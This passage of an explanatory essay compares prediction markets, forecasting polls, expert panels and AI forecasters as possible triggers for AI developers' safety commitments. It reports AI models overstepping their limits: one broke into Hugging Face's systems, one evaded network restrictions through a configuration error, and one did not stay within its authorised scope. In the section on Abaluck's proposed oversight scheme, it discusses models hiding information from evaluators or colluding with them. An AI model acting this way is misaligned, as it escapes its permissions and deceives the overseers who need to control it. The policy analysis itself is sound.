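# Prediction markets versus expert forecasts, and market probabilities as triggers for AI safety commitments

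## What market odds, crowd forecasts, expert panels and safety triggers are

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI system reaches a named milestone by the end of next year trades at 30 cents. Traders and journalists commonly read that price as a probability of about 30%, called the market-implied probability. Suppose also that an AI company has promised to add safeguards once the price reaches 40 cents. The promise leaves part of a safety decision to the people who trade the contract. Whether it is sensible depends on what the price measures and on whether other forecasters would give a better estimate.

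Such a promise would fit best in a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers require which safeguards. A capability trigger is a rule that requires safeguards once tests show that a model has a stated ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. A forecast trigger requires them once the forecast probability of a stated event passes a threshold, so it can take effect before anyone has built a model with that ability. A market trigger is a forecast trigger whose probability comes from a market price, as in the example. Any forecast used this way needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event counts as having happened.

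### How disagreement produces a price

If the contract costs 30 cents, a trader who puts the chance of the milestone at 50% will want to buy it, because she expects it to pay 50 cents on average. A trader who puts the chance at 10% will want the opposite contract, which costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the milestone is missed, because he expects it to pay 90 cents on average. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until buyers want exactly as many contracts as sellers offer.

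What the resting price has to do with probability is less obvious, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, supplied a model. They assume that each further dollar matters less to a trader the more she already has (in economists' terms, logarithmic utility). A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q*, facing a price *p*, then wants

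*x* = *y* (*q* − *p*) / (*p* (1 − *p*))

contracts, a negative number meaning that she sells. With $1,000 and a belief of 40%, she buys about 476 contracts at 30 cents and spends $143. Demand rises in a straight line with the gap between belief and price, so the orders cancel out exactly when the price equals the average belief. Three equally rich traders who believe 10%, 20% and 60% settle on 30 cents.

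If the traders are not equally rich, the price is the average of their estimates weighted by wealth. If the optimist in that trio had three times as much money as each of the others, the price would become 42 cents, and the developer's safeguards would come into force although nobody had changed their mind. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this weighting may improve the forecast if the traders who have grown rich are those with a history of good judgement.

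The economist Charles Manski had objected that theory gave little reason to read prices as probabilities. In his model, traders don't mind risk, so each stakes everything whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, $100 buys about 300 contracts, while $100 on the other side, at 67 cents each, covers only about 150. The market therefore balances when there are twice as many sellers as buyers, which puts the price at the 67th percentile of beliefs. Similarly, a price of 30 cents implies only that 70% of traders put the chance below 30%; their average belief could be as low as 9% or as high as 51%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that this is the extreme case. They calculate that when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and their beliefs spread over ten percentage points or so, the price and the average belief typically differ by less than one point. The gap widens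 as beliefs spread further apart, and it is largest for prices near zero or $1.

A price is therefore roughly an average of traders' opinions, so it is a good forecast only if those opinions contain information.

### Hayek's argument

The classic reason to expect that they do comes from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning. Hayek argued that the knowledge a planner would need never exists in one place. Individuals hold it in scattered and often contradictory pieces, and much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place that no statistical office could collect. Prices still let people act on it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, though hardly any of them need to know why it rose.

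Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, traces the case for prediction markets back to this essay. AI illustrates how the argument extends from goods to events. A chip buyer might know that a large order has slipped by six months, an engineer that a training run went badly, and a benchmark's author how hard its unsolved problems are. No committee would include all of them, but each could trade on what they know, and their trades would move the price.

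Two things weaken the analogy with the tin market. Manufacturers who use tin have to buy it, but nobody has to buy a contract on an AI milestone, so the people with the relevant knowledge may never trade. Hayek also allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. A large part of the dispute over whom to ask is about how much a given milestone depends on science and how much on scattered facts about budgets, chips and staff.

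### Scoring a forecast: accuracy and calibration

Comparing forecasters takes a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

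The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) explains that forecasters paid according to such a rule earn the most on average by stating what they really believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. The incentive to be honest weakens in a contest that rewards only the top few places, since an entrant may do better by exaggerating and hoping for luck.

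Calibration is narrower than accuracy. It means that events given a probability of X% happen about X% of the time. If three of ten milestones are reached, a forecaster who gave each one 30% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A second forecaster who gave 80% to the three that were reached and 10% to the other seven is imperfectly calibrated, because all of her 80% events happened and none of her 10% events did. But she scores 0.019, and her forecasts are more useful because they distinguish the milestones that were reached from those that were not.

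A market trigger needs prices that are well calibrated and that respond to news. If events priced at 30 cents happen 45% of the time, a trigger set at 40 cents fires too late. A price that stays at 30 cents regardless of the news may still be well calibrated, but the trigger is useless because the price never reaches 40 cents.

### Four sources of a probability

**Real-money markets.** Anyone the exchange admits can bet money on an outcome. The two largest exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket. Someone who buys a contract for 30 cents gains 70 cents if she is right and loses 30 if she is wrong. Nobody computes an average of the traders' opinions, because trading combines them into the price.

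In the classic design, traders post offers to one another. When few people are trading, an automated market maker can offer to trade at any time, at a price that a formula adjusts after every purchase. One such formula, by the economist Robin Hanson, has a setting for liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a play-money market that fixed this setting at 250. With $1 contracts at that setting, one buyer could raise the price from 30 to 40 cents for about $39. The same move would cost far more in a deep market, but even there the raw price needs careful interpretation. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject and with the time left to run.

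In a **prediction poll**, people state probabilities, receive accuracy scores and have their answers combined, without any trading. The best-documented example is the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its recruits needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. According to Atanasov and colleagues, anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate, initially for $150 and later for $250, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard, and the top 2% were invited to become superforecasters, generalists selected for their record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

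The organisers did a good deal to the answers before publishing a number. For ordinary forecasters working in teams, they kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question. They then weighted by record, so that the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Last, they pushed the average *m* away from 50% with the formula

*m*ᵃ / (*m*ᵃ + (1 − *m*)ᵃ)

where *a* was 1.5. The reason for the push is that each person holds only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If ten people have ten separate reasons to say 70%, somebody who knew all ten reasons would say more than 70%. The formula turns 70% into 78%, and it turns 40% into 35%. A developer with a threshold of 40% would thus act on the plain average and stand still on the adjusted one, with the same people giving the same answers.

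An **expert panel** is a group of people chosen for their knowledge of a subject. Each makes a separate forecast, and the organisers report the median or mean. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest standing panel on AI, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. Its first three surveys drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They receive payment for taking part and further rewards that depend on a proper scoring rule. Those further rewards give them a reason to be accurate on questions that resolve soon, but can do little for a forecast about 2040. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) also argues that professional obligations or concern for their reputation can keep experts from saying what they think.

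The panel's organisers generally report medians, and use means where a person's answers must add up to 100%. The choice can matter considerably, since five experts who answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 85% have a mean of 30% but a median of 20%. Neither figure shows how widely the experts disagree. In Murphy and colleagues' survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, but a quarter of the panel gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that price and average belief were nearly identical when traders' beliefs had a ten-point spread. If traders in an AI contract disagree as widely as this panel did, they are well outside that spread.

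Panels often forecast dates as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast year was 2050. The survey defined artificial general intelligence roughly as a system that outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations. A forecast trigger would need such an answer restated as the probability that the event happens by a fixed date.

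**AI forecasters** are the newest source. Each is a language model, usually with software that searches for news and combines several attempts at the same question. The developer, not the model, benefits from accurate forecasts, by gaining a place on a public ranking. Averaging many runs of one model removes random variation between them but adds no knowledge that the model and its search tools lacked. Developers may also rescale the output statistically, much as the Good Judgment Project did with its crowd's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a sceptical review of claims about AI forecasters, covers one comparison in which a model beat the human crowd only after its forecasts, but not the crowd's, were rescaled.

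The main test is ForecastBench, also from the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the test uses questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster who always gave a 68% probability to the outcome that then happened would score about 0.10, and one who always gave it 72% would score about 0.08.

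The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap between the two had nearly closed by July 2026, though the margins of error were wide and further questions had not yet resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with human performance at one point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

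## What sets off developers' safety measures today, and the case for using forecasts

No AI developer is known to have tied a safety measure to a market price. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that rely mainly on capability triggers, which are based on tests of their models. The frameworks also include forecasts, but usually without a probability, a date or a named forecaster.

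### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind these frameworks in 2023 and explained it a year later in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. A developer or regulator commits in advance that if a model has ability X, the developer will hold it back until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky calls X the tripwire.

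His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Its developer could then release it only in a form that prevents even a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. The 10% is the probability of success if someone tried with a model that already exists, so this is not a forecast trigger.

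Developers can't test a model by having someone build a biological weapon with it, so they use approximations. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, or ask the model hard questions about biology. Most of these tests are easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Setting the buffer already requires some forecasting, because someone has to guess how far the next model will advance.

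Karnofsky also saw a political advantage. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, since the sceptics think it will require little more than some testing. Both groups could also accept a market trigger, because sceptics should expect the price to stay low.

### The frameworks in force

The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

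- a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- a model could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- AI systems have enough access and skill that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- AI could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, above all in AI research itself.

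The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more than the thresholds themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

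Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It may also choose to pause in other cases, as the April revision of its policy made explicit (Anthropic, 2026). A company that won't promise to stop alone after a bad test result is unlikely to promise it after a bad forecast, so a forecast trigger added to this policy would run into the same difficulty.

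OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. For computer security, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

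Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. In the 2024 version of its framework, as Karnofsky describes it, the company decided case by case which safeguards each level required. If a model reached the warning point before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or add other protections. Google revised the framework in 2025 and kept the capability levels.

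### Astra and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of a capability trigger at work. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in computer security, and it tightened its safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes new monitoring whenever Astra used tools and the company's strictest security rules for all work involving the model. A significant number of projects were still paused then because their computing environments did not yet meet the new standard. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6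 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

Astra's rating explains only some of the year's pauses. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI attributed this slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

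OpenAI later halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days because of a single incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 20 September a research model in training had exploited a configuration error to get around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

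Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step that no security or safety risk had prompted. The company planned to use the six-week delay to move engineers onto safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. This comes closest to acting on a forecast, but management made the decision without a published rule requiring it, and an outsider could not have predicted it from the company's policy.

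### Where the rules already ask for forecasts

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a forecast trigger. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, the company promised to strengthen its security if its models reached the High level or were "forecasted to reach" it. This makes sense because strong security takes time to build. But OpenAI did not specify who would make the forecast, how far ahead it would look or how likely the event would have to be, so a company could hold almost any internal opinion and still claim to have complied.

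Anthropic's automated-research threshold has a similar element. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to AI doing the research. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the rate of progress to double, fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a doubled year would bring about an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

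Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen under those conditions. So the company has to forecast actual progress and also estimate how fast the field would have moved without capable AI researchers. A prediction market contract on that estimate could not be settled by observation. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July to say that steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed without AI. It concedes that the threshold has been hard to apply.

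Earlier versions of the policy had the same problem. They included a buffer meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It also admitted that it had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not give confident ones. It thought the risk was minimal at the time, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

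The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025, comes closest to imposing a legal duty to forecast. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may take account of aggregate forecasts and surveys. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

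A developer could therefore consult a panel median or a set of market prices when it prepares its estimate. A high estimate would not require it to do anything in particular, because the Code doesn't tie safeguards to specific probabilities. Even so, much of what a forecast trigger needs already exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to show how the company's practices match the Code, has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. A forecast trigger would add a date, a probability and a promised response to these tiers.

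### Tests against forecasts

The case for staying with capability triggers is strong because an auditor can repeat a test, read what the model wrote and check whether the promised safeguard exists. A single probability is much harder to check. If a forecaster says 30% and the event does not happen, nobody can tell from that whether 30% was right.

Tests also measure something closer to the cause of the danger. When a model turns out to be good at breaking into networks, its developer knows which model needs safeguards and roughly what kind. If a market gave a 40% chance that some company's AI system would cause a major cyberattack within a year, that might be a good reason to worry, but a developer couldn't tell from it which of its own models to restrict. A test also doesn't require an exchange, traders or a judge to decide whether the event occurred, and the developer can run it on an unreleased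 model that outside traders have never seen. Testing also avoids a typical problem with forecast triggers, which is that a developer may pay for safeguards against an ability that never arrives.

All this assumes that the test finds the ability in time. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) objects that the abilities developers measure may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody was measuring. Karnofsky had conceded that a model that looks harmless in testing may prove more capable with different instructions, further training or more tools, and he doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a tripwire ability.

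The events of 2026 support the objection to some extent. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the model that broke into Hugging Face did its damage from below the top threshold. Astra did trigger that threshold, and OpenAI responded to preliminary evidence, which is how a buffer should work. But the secure environments were not ready and the company had to halt projects while it built them, so a year's warning would have helped a good deal.

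The Hugging Face case supports using only some kinds of forecast, though. A market on when OpenAI would announce its first Critical model would have missed the break-in, as the rating did. Anticipating the break-in would have required a forecast about security breaches.

Capability triggers are also becoming harder to audit. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist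 acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published.

I think lead time is the best argument for forecasts, and Anthropic's change of policy made it stronger. Suppose protecting a model's weights properly takes twelve months, and a dangerous ability arrives six months after the first warning in tests. A developer that starts work at the warning will be six months late. Under an if-then commitment, it waits until the safeguards are ready. Once a developer makes waiting conditional on what its competitors do, it can be sure of having the safeguards in time only if it starts before the warning, which means acting on a forecast.

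### Abaluck's automated insider forecasts

Abaluck wants forecasts made by AI systems to set off regulation. A government agency, or an outside body working for one, would build several forecasting programs on top of leading AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a laboratory carried on with its current plans. Regulators would watch the estimates on a dashboard and step in when the estimates passed a set level.

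He favors using machines because regulators need estimates almost in real time, and he argues that only AI models with access to a laboratory's internal work can supply them. These models could also cover many more events than public markets, where each contract needs enough trading to produce a useful price. Such access has some precedent, since Anthropic has begun working with human evaluators who have access much like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes to make such evaluators part of American legislation.

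Every forecast would be conditional, and Abaluck wants each one written as precisely as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. He specifies five parts and fills them in for a hypothetical future model, GPT-7:

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| The outcome and its severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
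| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| The place and population | Anywhere in the world, counting human deaths |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The first line matters most because it narrows a general question about disaster to one decision. It also suggests a remedy, since OpenAI could respond to a high forecast by adding the safeguards. The last line would be the hardest to judge, because investigators might never learn how much a chatbot had helped a terrorist who had died.

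If the probability crossed the threshold, Abaluck thinks the most natural response would be to pause further development of leading models. Human auditors would then examine the laboratory. Work would resume once the forecast probability of disaster, assuming work resumed, had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Capability triggers have no built-in rule for when to resume. A model that can design a weapon today will still be able to next month, so someone has to decide separately whether its safeguards are good enough. A forecast can account for both the model and its safeguards.

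Abaluck would test the evaluators before relying on them. He would first check whether inside information lets them beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as the release date of a flagship model, an unreleased model's benchmark scores or a company's valuation after a launch. He would then test them on events closer to the danger, such as how much an AI system can speed up the training of other models, how well it solves practical problems in a biology laboratory, or whether it can persuade people to do something costly. Anthropic has reported one such result. Its model Claude Mythos Preview made training a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with about 4 times for a skilled human. Abaluck asks whether evaluators could have predicted figures like that. Writing in June, he judged the best models about as good at forecasting as the median member of the public and still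 worse than superforecasters, so he would add less frequent superforecaster estimates until the models proved as good.

These checks are sensible, but they are less informative about forecasts of catastrophes. Questions about release dates and benchmark scores resolve often enough to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, whereas disasters that kill a million people are too rare. If no such disaster happens, a forecast of 2% earns a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 0.2% earns 0.000004, a difference too small to notice in any realistic record. Yet a regulator might shut down a laboratory at 2% and leave it alone at 0.2%. A good record on benchmarks would be some reason to believe the evaluators about catastrophes, though not a strong one.

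Secrecy raises practical problems for Abaluck's scheme. No laboratory would let a competitor's model read its code over an ordinary connection, so he would run the evaluators in sealed computing environments that release only the probabilities, plus explanations that only regulators could open. A laboratory, or one of its models, might also try to hide information or strike a bargain with an evaluator. To guard against this, he would use several evaluators of different origins without telling the laboratories which ones, audit whether the records are complete, and punish deliberate concealment with penalties that could include losing permission to train models. He accepts that no one could prevent all evasion by the models themselves, and he wants the evaluators to allow for it in their forecasts. He does not offer the scheme as a replacement for testing and monitoring.

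Abaluck leaves the exact trigger level for separate analysis. He writes that a chance of human extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action, but that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. Regulators would also have to decide in advance how to combine several risks into one headline number, and he suggests that they might use the largest. With three independent risks of 1%, 2% and 3%, the largest is 3%, while the chance that at least one of them happens is nearly 6%, so only the second figure would cross a 5% threshold.

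Markets would play a supporting role. The evaluators would use public market prices on related questions as one input among many. Laboratories could also run internal markets and give employees starting money that they had to trade with, which would draw in knowledgeable people who might otherwise never bet. Abaluck doesn't assume that insider forecasts by AI would be better than market prices or superforecasters. The last check he wants them to pass before any regulator relies on them is doing better on the same questions.

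## Markets, crowds and experts compared where the information is public

Advocates of prediction markets often say that markets and crowds beat experts. This is most plausible when nearly all the relevant information is public, as with next month's inflation rate or tomorrow's high temperature. On such questions, markets have often matched the best expert forecasts and sometimes beaten them slightly, but they have done badly where few informed people trade. In the best experiments, the forecasters' skill mattered more than whether they traded or simply stated probabilities.

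### Why a crowd could match an expert

An expert may forecast better than other people because she knows facts they don't, as an intelligence analyst or a company's finance director does, or because she interprets shared facts better. When the facts are public, her only advantage is interpretation, and a crowd can make up for some of that by averaging its members' forecasts.

Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, a bias *b* that everybody shares and a random part of her own with standard deviation *s*. The expected squared error of one forecaster is *b*² + *s*², while that of an average of *n* forecasters is

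*b*² + *s*² / *n*

If the shared bias is 3 percentage points and the random part is 10, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 109. The average of 25 forecasters has an expected squared error of 13, and the average of 1,000 has about 9. So the first 25 or so forecasters bring most of the benefit, and adding more does not remove the bias they share. Atanasov and colleagues note that averaging also helps when errors are correlated, but less.

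Crowds may also have a stronger incentive to keep up with the news. A trader who reads an announcement first can buy before the price moves. The Good Judgment Project gave forecasters in its prediction polls a similar incentive by scoring their most recent forecast every day, so an outdated forecast kept hurting their scores. An economist who answers a survey once has no such incentive to update the answer.

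### Comparing an average with an average

Averaging improves expert forecasts too, so it is unfair to compare a market with a single expert. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, measured how much difference averaging makes. They ran an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task under 18 schemes for motivating them, such as payment per unit or comparison with other workers. They showed economists and psychologists the results of three schemes and asked them to forecast the workers' effort under the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

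The individual forecasts were off by 8% of the average score. The average of all 208 forecasts was off by only 5% and beat 96% of the individual experts. Even an average of five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than one expert's. A market with an error of 6% would therefore have beaten the typical expert but not the panel's average, and its promoters could have reported that it beat the experts. Averaging 208 forecasts removes most random error, so most of the remaining 5% was probably error that the experts shared.

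DellaVigna and Pope also looked for ways to identify the more accurate experts in advance, but the usual credentials did not help. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and researchers with more citations did worse. Having published on the topic made no difference.

Students and online workers were worse than the experts at predicting how large the effects would be, but just as good at ranking the schemes from least to most effective. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, against 0.83 for the experts. The experts' advantage matters for a trigger, which depends on the level of a forecast. But that advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope selected people by effort, confidence and accuracy on a trial question. The top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students chosen this way did 15% better than the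 academic experts on the remaining questions.

Markets on scientific replication are easy to misread for the same reason. Before a team repeats a set of published experiments, academics trade contracts on which results will hold up. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) cites these as small markets that predicted well. Because the traders are scientists, their success is evidence that trading can combine expert opinions, but not that amateurs outdo experts. These markets should be compared with the average answer in a survey of scientists, as DellaVigna and Pope say researchers in this field have done.

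Dana and colleagues collected market prices and stated probabilities from the same people at the same time. They used a Good Judgment Project market in which 535 volunteers had to state their own probability every time they placed an order. The market covered 113 yes-or-no geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a given date. Dana and colleagues use the doubled version of the Brier score, on which always answering 50% scores 0.5.

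Market prices scored 0.227 and the plain average of the traders' stated beliefs scored 0.283, which looks like a clear win for trading. Dana and colleagues then applied the Good Judgment Project's usual adjustments one at a time, with settings they had fixed using an earlier year's data:

| How they combined the stated beliefs | Brier score (doubled) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of answers | 0.249 |
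| More weight for people with a good record | 0.217 |
| Average pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |

The beliefs ended up slightly more accurate than the prices, though the difference could be due to chance. Since the people were the same throughout, the market's early lead came from how trading combines opinions. Trading gives outdated views little influence and confident people more, and a formula can do the same.

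The simple mean of the price and the combined beliefs also scored 0.210. It was reliably better than the price alone, with a lower error on 85% of the questions. The beliefs traders reported to the researchers therefore contained information that their trades had not put into the price, which is awkward for the theory that market prices reflect what traders know.

### Markets and prediction polls in a randomised test

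Outside experiments, people choose whether to trade, so a market's success may simply reflect who takes part. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to either a market or a prediction poll. More than 2,400 participants in the Good Judgment Project forecast 261 events over two seasons. The market ranked them by earnings, and the poll ranked them by Brier score. Some poll participants worked alone and others in teams.

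Market prices beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons, but the team polls beat the market once the researchers had made the same three adjustments. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions, and by the last few weeks before an answer was due, markets and team polls were about equally accurate. A developer that wants a year's warning of an AI milestone would therefore be relying on a market at the stage when these markets did worst against the polls.

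Part of that weakness may have come from the market design. Participants traded with one another, so prices were uninformative on new questions with few traders. In a separate test with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues compared this design with an automated market maker, which produced more accurate forecasts. Its advantage appeared largest on questions that were new or had attracted few traders. All these markets used play money, and each trader received $10,000 of it. Dana and colleagues cite earlier research in which play-money markets did as well as real-money ones, but this experiment can't show whether higher stakes would have helped.

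For the tournament's fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues used the market maker and added a comparison between elite forecasters (the project's superforecasters) and everyone else. Each group produced forecasts on 136 questions, again scored on the doubled scale:

| | Prediction market | Team prediction poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Elite forecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

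Elite forecasters had about 21% less error than ordinary ones, although there were fewer than a third as many of them. Polls had less error than markets, but this difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Even a plain average of the elite forecasters' answers beat the ordinary forecasters' fully weighted and adjusted forecast by 15%.

The elite market and the elite poll distinguished events from non-events about equally well, but the market had more than twice the calibration error (0.021 against 0.009). A trigger set at a particular probability depends on calibration, so this difference somewhat favours the poll. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the elite forecasters were not assigned at random. Of the 107 who already had elite status, 85 chose the poll.

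These results suggest that the first thing to consider when choosing a source is who is forecasting. An exchange open to everyone can't select its traders, but markets can at least help find good forecasters. People who earned elite status by trading later did as well in a prediction poll as people who earned it in polls.

### Inflation and interest rates

Professional forecasters regularly predict economic statistics, which gives markets an established benchmark that the Good Judgment Project's questions lacked. Kalshi has offered contracts on many of these statistics since 2021. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, compared the prices of those contracts with professional forecasts.

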